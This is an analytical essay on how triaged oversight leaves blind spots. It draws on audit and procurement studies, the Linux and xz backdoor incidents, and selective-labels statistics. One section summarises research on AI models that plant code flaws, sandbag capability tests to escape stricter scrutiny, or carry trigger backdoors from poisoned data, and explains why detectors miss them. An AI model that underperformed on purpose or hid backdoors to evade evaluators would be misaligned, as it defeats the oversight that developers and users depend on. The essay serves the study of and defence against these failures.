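*Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?* (Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson, 2014) found that people in an audit-like role matched their effort to risk less closely when the risk came from someone's deliberate choices than when the same risk was unintentional. Spreading effort more evenly could give lightly checked areas more scrutiny, but the finding doesn't show that participants had worked out where a dishonest person would act.

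### Telling managers that auditors think ahead

Auditors may be able to deter some fraud just by convincing managers that they think strategically. Chez Sealy of the University of Alabama and Chad Simon of Utah State University tested this in a 2025 study. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes the study's three levels of reasoning. Auditors at the first level follow standard procedures, those at the second consider how managers might manipulate the accounts, and those at the third also anticipate how managers will react to the audit.

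According to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025), managers saw less risk in fraud when auditors seemed to be repeating last year's steps. Managers who heard that their auditors used either of the higher levels of reasoning thought fraud was more likely to be caught and were less likely to commit it.

The warning also led managers who still chose fraud to try harder to hide it. The University of Alabama reports that the remaining fraud was harder to detect, while Utah State University reports only that managers expected to put more effort into hiding it, which is weaker evidence.

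Suppose auditors normally catch five of ten frauds, so five go undetected. If a warning reduces the number of frauds to six but auditors then catch only 30% of them, about four go undetected and the warning has helped. If they catch only 10%, more than five go undetected and the warning has made things slightly worse.

Sealy and Simon's warning described how the auditors think, not which items they would check, so it is only loosely related to apparent complexity. The warning is easy to give because auditors don't have to change the audit, but that may limit how long it works. Utah State University suggests that it is most useful when a new audit partner arrives or managers have little experience with the auditors.

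### Leaving things out

Managers may also prefer misstatements that look accidental. *Error or Fraud?* (2020) describes experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers chose to omit a transaction from the accounts rather than record one improperly, and to leave critical information out of the supporting documents.

The auditors judged misstatements caused by omissions to be less intentional and reacted to them with less scepticism. The American Accounting Association points out that managers prefer the method that auditors are least inclined to recognise as fraud.

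The auditors here were judging apparent intent, not apparent complexity. But an omission can also seem less complex, because it leaves less to look at. In code, the nearest equivalent is a small deletion, such as the two lines disabled in the Debian case. Even if a reviewer finds the problem, an adversary who deleted something can plausibly claim they thought it was unnecessary.

### Honest auditors under inspection

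People can also take less care with lightly checked work without wanting to deceive anyone. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator that inspects auditors' work, concentrates on audits of companies whose accounts are more likely to be wrong. Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* estimates that it inspected the audits of roughly 9% of US public companies in 2018.

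Bhaskar's experiment gave each participant two clients to audit over 20 periods, one riskier than the other. Effort cost money but produced better information about the clients' accounts. Participants took a loss for giving a client a bad report, and a much larger one for approving accounts that later proved wrong. Some participants also faced inspections, which were more likely to cover the riskier client and brought financial and social penalties for too little effort. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that the most profitable choices were the same with and without inspections.

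Inspections increased effort, but only for the riskier client. For the safer client, participants became more likely to approve the accounts after a strong sign that they were wrong. Bhaskar's analysis suggests that the threat of inspection made people anxious and drew their attention to the client more likely to be inspected. A preliminary version of the experiment gave the same results. But a similar experiment with looser limits on resources suggested that the harm occurs mainly when resources are tight.

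Detzen, Gold and Wright found a more direct transfer of effort in an experiment. They asked 182 experienced auditors to plan an audit and varied how likely inspectors were to look at a particular account. When an inspection was more likely, the auditors planned more hours for that account and fewer for the others, even those with a high risk of misstatement.

In Bhaskar's experiment the chance of inspection followed the risk of misstatement, while Detzen and colleagues varied it separately from that risk. Neither experiment tied inspection to apparent complexity, so they are only indirect evidence about triage by complexity. But they suggest that accidental flaws can also move in response to a triage rule. Programmers who know that nobody reads their small changes might test those changes less carefully and make more honest mistakes in them. An overseer relying on old data about where mistakes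 occur would then underestimate the risk in simple-looking work.

### Auctions and direct contracts in Chile

The best evidence from real work comes from public purchasing in Chile. Hospitals, schools, ministries and other public bodies there have two main ways to award a contract. In an auction, the body publishes its selection criteria and any qualified firm can bid. In a direct contract, an official chooses the supplier, usually after getting a single quote, and has to give one of 21 permitted reasons for not holding an auction. The government wanted more auctions because they are more open and competitive, but *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that government audits led public bodies to hold fewer auctions.

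The explanation seems to be the auditors' checklist. It contained 53 checks aimed especially at auctions, but only four to seven for direct contracts. Other checks, such as whether the goods arrived on time, could apply to both. The Comptroller, Chile's national audit agency, normally recorded only the infractions its auditors found. At the researchers' request, it audited another 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check. According to a Cato Institute research brief, the auditors did not know why they were collecting the extra information.

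| Average for each audited contract | Direct contract | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Chance of a formal follow-up investigation | 12% | 24% |

These differences hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the type of product and the size of the purchase. About 90% of the extra checks concerned the award of the contract, where the two procedures differ most. The figures also imply that auditors found about one infraction for every 11 checks under either procedure. So officials running auctions were apparently no more careless at each step, and auditors found more infractions in auctions because they checked more things.

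An honest official therefore has a reason to avoid auctions. If each check has a 9% chance of exposing a slip, the 19 checks on a direct contract will expose 1.7 slips on average, and the 51 checks on an auction will expose 4.6. An official who chooses the direct contract avoids almost two-thirds of the expected findings without being any more careful.

Officials did care about such findings. In a later survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% rated the consequences of such findings as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. Fewer than 20% thought criminal penalties, demotion or dismissal were very likely, but many more expected a reprimand or damage to their professional reputation.

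### How the researchers measured the effect

Gerardino and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Comparing all audited bodies with unaudited ones would be misleading, because the Comptroller tended to audit larger and riskier bodies. In 2011 and 2012 the Comptroller gave public bodies a secret importance score, based on features such as budget and staff numbers. It then divided the medium-risk bodies into groups of high, medium and low importance.

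The Comptroller was more likely to audit a body just above a cutoff than one just below it, although the two were otherwise much alike. The bodies did not know that the score existed, so they could not adjust their size to avoid an audit. If purchasing changes abruptly at the cutoff, the additional audits are the likely cause.

Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points. It also reduced the share of spending through auctions by 6.9 to 8.9 points, depending on the statistical method, and increased the share through direct contracts by 6.1 to 7.7 points. For comparison, bodies in the sample made about 67% of their purchases by value through auctions and 17% through direct contracts.

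These figures average over many bodies whose chance of an audit rose only modestly, so the effect on each audited body was probably larger. Dividing the fall in auctions by the rise in audits gives an effect of 38 to 49 percentage points. Gerardino and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because the cutoff affected the number of audits too weakly to make it reliable. The evidence that audits reduced auctions is much stronger than the evidence on how large the reduction was per audit.

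The timing fits the explanation. The bodies above and below the cutoff behaved similarly before the audits, then diverged during the audit year. The gap roughly halved the following year. By then, some of the comparison bodies had had their own audits, and others may have heard about the checklist. In the survey, 80% of officers said they learned about the auditing process from other public bodies, so knowledge of a rule can spread well beyond the people it has affected.

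The researchers also considered other explanations. Audited bodies were no less likely to face another audit the next year, so officials had little reason to expect a break from scrutiny. Audits also did not leave officials too busy to hold auctions, since the median officer in the survey spent only five hours on one.

### Honest and dishonest reasons look alike

More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from those using the "emergency" exemption, and a claimed emergency is difficult to disprove afterwards. The share of emergency contracts rose by four or five percentage points, from around 1%. Real emergencies are unlikely to have become so much more common in bodies with slightly higher secret scores, so some officials were probably misusing the exemption.

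After the audits, contracts were less likely to go to new suppliers, large firms and firms from other regions. Gerardino and colleagues say this is consistent with favouritism, but an official who only wanted to avoid trouble might also choose a local firm that had delivered before. The purchasing records would look the same in both cases, so they don't show that the officials were corrupt.

The shift could be costly whatever the motive. Prices rose by about 10% to 15% among products the researchers could compare. But products with clear units, such as litres or kilograms, made up only 2.2% of purchases by value, and the price analysis used only those whose procedure had changed most, so the result may not apply to other purchases, such as services.

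Of these cases, the Chilean checklist is the closest to rationing review by apparent complexity, because auditors made more checks on procedures with more steps. Two important differences remain. The additional steps in an auction are partly safeguards, so avoiding them removed protection as well as paperwork. The checklist also determined how many checks a contract received once auditors were examining it, whereas a triage rule determines which items they examine closely.

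A similar problem could arise in a software team that requires a design document, a security questionnaire and two approvals for every large change. Honest programmers might split up their work or label it an urgent fix. The team could not tell from the number of urgent fixes which ones, if any, an adversary had written. The Comptroller later made audits more likely where bodies used direct contracts, and a software team could likewise check urgent fixes more closely.

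### Contracts priced just below a limit

Governments also commonly require a stricter procedure for purchases above a price limit. An official can get under the limit by lowering the estimated price or splitting one purchase in two. Researchers look for bunching, an unusually large number of contracts just below a limit and unusually few just above it. If there were 40 contracts between $95,000 and $100,000 but only 10 between $100,000 and $105,000, a limit of $100,000 would be a likely reason.

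*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) documents this pattern in the Czech Republic. After a reform let officials choose which firms could compete for contracts below certain values, contracts bunched just under those values. Those contracts were also more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. This suggests corruption more strongly than the bunching does, because an official who only wants less paperwork has no obvious reason to choose such a firm.

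In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2023), Szucs studied a similar choice in Hungary. According to Gerardino and colleagues, Szucs found that auctions led to lower prices and more productive suppliers than direct contracts did.

The audited bodies in Chile behaved differently, although Chile also had price limits. Officials could use a direct contract for any purchase below about $750, and did not have to use the national purchasing system below about $225. But audits did not noticeably increase the share of spending on these very small purchases, and most of the shift to direct contracts came from contracts of above-average size. Claiming an emergency may have been easier than splitting a large order into many tiny ones.

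Price is a fairly close parallel to the number of lines or files in a code change. An overseer can see all three measures of size before examining the work, and the author has some control over them. Vercel's rule that any change to 100 or more files is high risk could produce the same kind of bunching, with an unusually large number of changes touching 98 or 99 files. This bunching would be a reason to look at those changes more closely, but not proof of bad intent. Many teams ask programmers to keep their changes small, and an honest programmer might stop at 99 files to avoid a delay.

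### Health-care claims with perfect paperwork

In health insurance, false claims can pass because their paperwork is correct. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British police detective, described the problem in *License to Steal* (1996). American insurers processed most claims by computer. The software checked, for example, that the patient had cover, the codes were valid and the treatment fitted the diagnosis. If a claim passed these checks, the insurer could pay it without anyone confirming that the treatment had taken place.

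These checks help catch honest billing mistakes, because a wrong code often creates a visible inconsistency. But a fraudster can invent a treatment and still enter every code correctly. Sparrow also pointed out that when insurers explain why they rejected a claim, they teach fraudsters how to complete the next one.

Claims here attracted scrutiny for irregular form, which is quite different from apparent complexity. A long and expensive claim could pass if its codes were consistent, while a simple one with a typing error could be held up. The insurer's software more closely resembles the automated tests that serve as a light check on code. A false claim can satisfy every billing rule, and a planted flaw can pass every test, because the checks don't cover what is wrong. Insurers also explain why they rejected a claim, much as Meta's risk tool shows authors which lines made their change look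 risky.

Sparrow's account explains how this kind of fraud works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds, and it describes the systems of the 1990s. Insurers have since made more use of software that looks for odd patterns across many claims, such as a doctor billing for more than 24 hours in a day. A fraudster then has to keep the whole set of claims looking ordinary, which probably limits how much they can steal before somebody notices.

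## Hidden flaws in simple-looking code, and AI models that look weak

The best-known attempts to plant flaws in open-source software only partly support the argument. The flaws looked ordinary but not necessarily simple, and in the more serious case the attacker also relied on files so tedious that hardly anyone would read them. AI models that deliberately do badly on a test raise a similar problem, because evaluators may then examine them less. Researchers have built such models and have often failed to identify them.

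### The Linux kernel in 2003

In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper. Some disliked BitKeeper, so the company behind it also provided a second copy in an older system. That November, McVoy told the kernel's mailing list that somebody had altered the second copy directly, apparently after breaking into the computer that held it (*BK2CVS problem*, 2003).

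The important edit added two lines that created a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author has chosen. The lines would have let an ordinary program take full control of the computer. According to Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013), an expert reading them casually would have taken them for harmless error checking.

Every night a program compared the second copy with the original, and it found the edit when one file did not match. McVoy's company corrected the file within 24 hours. The program compared every file, so it did not matter that the edit was short and looked harmless.

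Reading the lines was less reliable. McVoy posted them to the mailing list without noticing what the code did. Other developers worked it out within 25 minutes, and McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that." All of them already knew that nobody had approved the lines, a warning an ordinary reviewer would not have had.

The intruder bypassed review altogether, so the case doesn't show how a triage rule would have treated the edit. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said that the second copy did not feed into official releases and that someone would at least read through any emailed change to a core file. McVoy thought a developer working from the second copy might have sent the lines in unknowingly. A reviewer would then have seen them as a small part of a trusted colleague's work.

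### xz in 2024

Comparing copies helps against an outsider who tampers with one of them, but much less against a malicious maintainer who can change the original, as happened with xz Utils, a data-compression package used in many Linux systems.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, trace the attacker's involvement from October 2021 to March 2024. The attacker began with minor improvements, reviewed other people's code competently and gradually took over routine jobs from the project's only maintainer. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed that maintainer to accept more help. Most of the attacker's work was on documentation and translations. Only eight commits (recorded edits) contained malicious code, all from 2024.

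*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by the same attacker across several projects. An overseer who picked one at random would have had less than a 2% chance of choosing a malicious one, and would still have had to recognise it.

Freund, a database developer who disclaimed any expertise in security, found the backdoor by investigating its symptoms rather than by reviewing code. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power and that Valgrind, the debugging tool from the Debian case, was reporting errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first affected release. By then it had reached mostly test versions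 of Linux.

Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, credits the discovery of the XZ backdoor to luck and to a community of curious developers who were free to investigate odd behaviour. Corbet also asks why projects still use build systems "that almost nobody understands", and how to get better review of code that "makes eyes glaze over".

The attacker benefited because people rarely scrutinized routine maintenance by a trusted person, and few would willingly read the test data and build scripts where the harmful material was hidden. A triage rule based on apparent complexity would probably have passed the translations and might have selected the build scripts for review. But that would have helped only if the reviewer could understand the scripts, and a reviewer who gave up would have approved them anyway.

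*Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes this as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. Two cases are far too few to show where attackers usually plant flaws.

### Planted flaws in a controlled test

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed six AI models to plant flaws in real maintenance work from 14 open-source libraries. The researchers confirmed that 1,088 of the flaws worked, then asked three AI reviewers to find and repair them. The reviewers caught 85%, 88% and 91% of the flaws.

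The reviewers did best on single changes. When the attacking model had only a description of the task, at most 2.3% of its flaws still worked after review. When it could spread a flaw over a history of 50 to 199 real changes, between 17% and 24% still worked. The tasks also differed between these two settings, so Yang and colleagues tested one reviewer on the same 143 attacks with and without the full history. It caught 80% when it saw the full history, and 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them.

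So planted flaws survived more often in a large body of work than in a single change, the reverse of what the argument about triage predicts. But every reviewer received every change and knew what kind of flaw to look for, so no triage rule gave the simple changes a lighter check. The results suggest that a short change is a poor place to hide a flaw if somebody examines it. They also suggest that second opinions help, since a reviewer from another company caught about two-thirds of the flaws that a reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude had missed.

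### When a model looks weak

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and use the results to decide what safeguards each model needs. Suppose a company reserves its most thorough security testing for models that solve at least half of a set of hacking problems. A model that could solve 70% but deliberately solves only 40% avoids that testing. Measured ability determines how thoroughly the model is tested, just as apparent complexity determines how thoroughly code is reviewed, and in both cases the party being examined can influence the measure.

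The comparison is limited because a company releases far fewer models than code changes, so it can examine each model more closely. A model may also underperform without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that faulty training could cause this by accident, or a malicious developer could train a model to look weak. A misleadingly low score can therefore be accidental or planted, like a flaw in code, and it is a problem either way.

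### The UK auditing game

Researchers showed in 2024 that leading models could underperform selectively when told to. Whether an evaluator can detect this is a harder question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied it with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI by running a contest between two teams of three or four people.

The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to decide which were sandbagging. Two underperformed on at least one test unless they received a secret password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the missing ability. The other three were benign, though two had odd behaviors meant to confuse the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with permission.

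| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | Wrong | Right |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | Right | Wrong |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look larger | Wrong | Wrong |

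The blue team judged one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. A judgment counted as correct if the team was at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that a benign model was. Taylor and colleagues note that the team probably exaggerated its confidence to win under these rules.

After the first round, the blue team wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar's mistakes closely resembled those of a real, weaker model, and the investigators saw no reason for suspicion when they read its answers.

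The investigators made the opposite mistake with Yew, an ordinary small model that the red team had made look larger by adding layers that did nothing. They expected more from a model of that size, so they read its ordinary failures as suspicious and were 95% confident that it was sandbagging. Apparent size misled them about ability, much as line counts can mislead a code reviewer about risk.

Training was the most useful method. For each test it tried, the blue team trained a model on a single correct answer and measured how much its score improved. Cedar's score rose sharply on many tests, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks, the only ones on which Oak was sandbagging. Later analysis found that Oak's score would have risen by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. Oak went undetected partly because the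 team had used up its review budget.

But a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab, which was benign, improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. Oak's improvement was much larger than the 13 points the password unlocked, so training may have taught it something new as well as revealing what it could already do.

An overseer who only wants to find out what a model can do may not need to know whether it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. Developers could apply it to every model, however weak it looked. But they would need correct answers to the right kind of task, since training on other tasks did not work against selective sandbagging like Oak's.

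It is also unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. Models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own. One blue team examined only ten models, which is too few to estimate how often such investigations fail. Five of the ten were in an easier practice round, where the team caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the benign ones.

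### Other signs of holding back

One test for sandbagging comes from psychology. To check whether a patient is exaggerating a memory problem, doctors sometimes give a multiple-choice test on which even a guesser would get some answers right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who scores well below chance must know many of the right answers to avoid them. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser would average 25 correct answers and have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer.

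The small models in that study did not show this pattern when told to underperform. They tended to favour answers in particular positions, whether or not they were right. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines that habit as a possible warning sign, but cautions that a sufficiently capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers. A model with Cedar's behaviour might not score below chance at all.

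Detectors can also become much less reliable after a model changes. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues tested detectors on small models. After a model had adapted to one text-based detector, the detector's score fell from 0.978 to 0.560, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Backdoors in models that score normally

A model can also contain a backdoor that responds to a trigger, such as a particular word in its instructions. Someone can create one by poisoning the training data, which means mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones. The model only has to look normal when the trigger is absent, so it need not look weak.

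In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to see whether a defender could find the triggers. The models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of matching clean models' scores, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would have seen little reason to investigate. Scores on one of the tests, which measures truthfulness, moved by up to 10%, which might serve as a warning. But the researchers measured that shift against clean versions of the same models, which they assume a real defender would not have.

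The most successful search tried about 24,000 words and ranked them by how often each one set off the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17. Some of the failures are unsurprising because the backdoor barely worked. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list, and a defender might not think to include it. Three other, more elaborate methods never found the trigger, and the researchers conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

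Sampling a model's ordinary output may not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. The researchers let it write freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor. An overseer could carefully read hundreds of these samples and learn nothing about the backdoor, because the condition that activates it almost never arises by chance.

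Screening what goes into a model is also difficult. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, reports that one security scanner detected only 4% to 6% of triggers made by inserting words. The scanner's makers had designed it for a different kind of attack, so the result is a poor guide to what a specialised tool could do. More broadly, a few poisoned examples can be hard to tell from the enormous amount of harmless material around them.

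Poisoned data can do harm even without a trigger. For example, it might teach a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is useless in that case. An overseer has to look for vulnerabilities in the code itself, and so must again decide how much of it to check closely.

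### Ability, tendency and observed behaviour

No published study seems to have tested whether an AI model adapts to triage based on apparent complexity. Researchers could test this directly by giving AI authors a reason to get a flaw past review, then telling some of them that reviewers concentrate on large changes and others that reviewers choose changes at random. If the first group put more of its flaws in small changes, that would be evidence of adaptation. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is the nearest equivalent, but its attackers had no triage rule to exploit.

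Existing studies mostly concern ability. AI models can plant working flaws when told to, and researchers can train models to hide what they can do. Neither finding shows that a model would plant flaws or hide its abilities unprompted. Even under direct instructions, willingness varied. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 22% of the attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 15%, while each of the other attackers refused fewer than 5%.

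A few studies examine models' tendency to underperform when they have a reason to. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that information about a test's consequences can lead models to underperform even if nobody has trained them to deceive. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a fictional test for dangerous abilities, in which high scorers undergo a procedure that reduces their capabilities. Underperforming on it would show that a model is willing to sandbag in some circumstances, but not that it has done so on a real test.

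These experiments do not show how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the models, trained them or designed the situation. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably detect sandbagging by the models of the time. Models have become much more capable since then, and laboratories' monitoring has had gaps.

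## Why review records cannot show what was never reviewed

Review records can't show a team how many flaws slip through in simple-looking changes, because a flaw is recorded only if somebody finds it, and people mostly find flaws where they look closely. In the example of 1,000 changes a week, deep reviews catch 16 of the 20 flaws in complex changes, while light checks catch about one of the 9 in simple changes. The records therefore make a complex change look 160 times as likely to be flawed as a simple one, when it is actually 20 times as likely.

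### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true answer for a case, such as whether a change was flawed, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which ones anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases them.

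D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. D'Amour could check whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers had granted and the AI would have refused. But there was no repayment to check for loans that the AI would have granted and officers had refused, because those loans were never made.

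Review records show only the flaws that reviewers found in the changes they reviewed. The team could therefore use them to test which of those flaws a new triage rule would miss by skipping some reviews, but not what a rule would catch by sending more simple changes to deep review.

An unreviewed flaw still exists and may eventually cause trouble, whereas a loan that nobody made can never default. Incident reports can therefore supply some of what review records miss, but only for flaws that someone notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one AI agent system, acknowledges that its collection contains only failures that were eventually noticed.

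Statistical corrections usually estimate the missing answers from similar cases that somebody examined. The exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) require overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. A rule that never sends simple changes to deep review leaves no deeply reviewed ones to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using decisions on which experts are consistent. That is risky here, because reviewers who consistently approve short changes out of habit would make those changes look safe.

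### Three weeks of learning from the record

The problem can get worse if the team uses its records to decide where to look next. Suppose it first splits its 100 deep reviews evenly between complex and simple changes, then divides them each week in proportion to the flaws it recorded the week before.

| Week | Deep reviews of complex changes | Deep reviews of simple changes | Flaws recorded in complex changes, out of 20 | Flaws recorded in simple changes, out of 9 |
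|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 94 | 6 | 15.2 | 0.9 |

Simple changes contain 31% of the flaws throughout, but their share of the recorded flaws falls from 12% to 6%. The allocation then stays the same, because under the rule, 6% of the recorded flaws gives simple changes 6 of the next 100 deep reviews.

The team's weekly catch has risen from about 10 flaws to about 16, so it has little reason to worry. For accidental flaws at these rates, moving deep reviews to complex changes is the right decision. But the team might not notice if simple changes got worse. If the number of flaws in them doubled to 18, the team would record only about one more a week, which it could easily put down to chance. A planted flaw designed to pass the light check would probably add nothing to the record.

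RADAR may contain a similar loop. Adams and colleagues explain that an automated runbook qualifies partly because people have rarely rejected its changes. Once people stop reading those changes, they have fewer chances to reject one.

### Confident errors

AI systems often send a person only the cases where their confidence is low and decide the rest alone. This works if the system's confidence is low whenever it is wrong. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calls the low-confidence cases "known unknowns" and the system's confident errors "unknown unknowns". Reviewers who are sent only the low-confidence cases never see the confident errors.

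They tested another way of finding these errors on two systems that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. They paid members of the public up to 50 cents for each page a system misjudged, and paid most for its most confident mistakes. For comparison, students inspected a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band.

The adult-content system misclassified more than 25% of the pages that players submitted and 16% of the randomly sampled pages. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the system had rated the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the random sample were near misses. The players' errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn to recognise them.

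The comparison overstates the players' success, because they could see the system's verdict on a page before deciding whether to submit it, and the researchers counted only submitted pages. Since the players were looking for failures, their results show that a blind spot exists but not how often it affects ordinary pages.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how well a model's confidence works for choosing which answers a person should check. Three small language models answered about 6,100 questions on company accounts. Wang then asked each model each question eight more times and called its original answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

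Wang then supposed that people could check a fifth of the answers, and ranked the answers by signs of doubt that were easier to obtain, such as the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct. Checking the most doubtful fifth caught 32% to 38% of all errors, compared with 20% for random checking. But it caught only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, it caught at most 11% of them, less than random checking would catch.

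Tools that read a model's internal activity did better, catching 26% to 40% of the confident errors. But they need access to the model's internals, and a tool trained on one set of financial questions performed much worse on another. Wang did not test larger models, which may judge their own answers better.

Asking the same question repeatedly does not necessarily expose a confident error. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. On one benchmark, 68% of one system's errors showed no disagreement across 20 attempts. Confident errors can also be serious. *ELICITED* (2026) tested AI models that sort emergency patients by urgency and found that most were at least about as confident when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency as when they were right.

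Tuning can reduce the number of errors that escape review. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system that predicted the outcomes of 1,000 human-rights cases and referred some of them to a person. Tuning cut the share of all cases that were both wrong and unreviewed from 3.8% to 0.5%. But the published figures imply that the tuned system decided only about one case in six by itself. The untuned system decided about one in four and caught 72% of its errors, roughly what it would have caught by referring the same number of cases at random. Saka, who works for a legal-AI company, also had the correct outcome of every case to tune with, whereas a team doesn't have the correct answers for work it has never examined.

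### Treating missing evidence as a reason to look

Past findings can guide review without creating a blind spot. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used an AI model to work out which stage of treatment cancer patients had reached. They simulated three ways of choosing patients for a clinician to check, using 136 patients whose correct stage they already knew. To reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5%, clinicians had to check 82% of patients when choosing at random, 62% when guided by the model's confidence, and 45% when guided by clinicians' earlier findings.

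The method based on earlier findings did best, which seems to be the opposite of what the feedback loop would suggest. The two differ in how they treat missing evidence. The method starts by treating each of the model's decisions as no better than a coin toss, and its confidence rises only as clinicians check similar ones, so an unfamiliar pattern goes towards the front of the queue. In the three-week example, by contrast, a class with few recorded flaws loses deep reviews even if it has few only because nobody looked.

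A software team could copy this by recording how many deep reviews each kind of change has had, as well as how many flaws those reviews found. The records would help less against an adversary, who could submit good changes of one kind until the team trusted changes of that kind.

### Weighting what a random sample finds

A random sample can repair the measurement, provided the team knows each change's chance of selection. Each flaw found then counts as one divided by that chance:

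estimated number of flaws = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) over the flaws found

This is inverse-probability weighting, specifically the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If the team reviews every complex change and a random 10 of the 900 simple ones, each flaw it finds in a complex change counts once. Each simple change has a 1 in 90 chance of selection, so a flaw found in one counts as 90. Wang used the same correction after measuring confidence for every wrong answer but only a random 1,500 of each model's correct ones.

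An estimate of 90 flawed changes from a single flaw is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to about 400. If there are 9 flaws and a deep review finds every flaw in the sample, the team will find none in about nine weeks out of ten and estimate zero. In most of the other weeks it will find one and estimate 90. The estimates average 9, but no single week's estimate is close to that.

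Real reviews also miss some flaws. If a deep review catches 80%, the average estimate will be 7.2, and the team has to divide by 0.8 to correct it. To do that, the team must know the catch rate, which it might measure by planting harmless test flaws. The catch rate for a well-hidden backdoor may be much lower than for an ordinary mistake, and reviewing a larger sample would not reveal that.

Weighting also fails for any change that had no chance of selection, because the formula would divide by zero. A minimum sampling rate prevents this. The rate can be low, but lower rates make the estimates less precise.

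### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the team samples ten simple changes a week for 30 weeks and finds all 300 clean. If a fraction p of simple changes is flawed, and reviews catch every flaw, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 1%. If reviews catch only 80% of flaws, the limit rises to about 1.25%. With 900 simple changes a week, there could still be around ten flaws each week. Lowering the limit to a tenth of its value would take 3,000 clean reviews.

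The sample provides far less reassurance about a single planted flaw. The team received 27,000 simple changes over the 30 weeks. If one contained a backdoor, the sample had a 1.1% chance of including it, and review would then have had an 80% chance of exposing it. Someone who initially put the chance of a backdoor at 50% should still put it at about 49.8% after 300 clean reviews.

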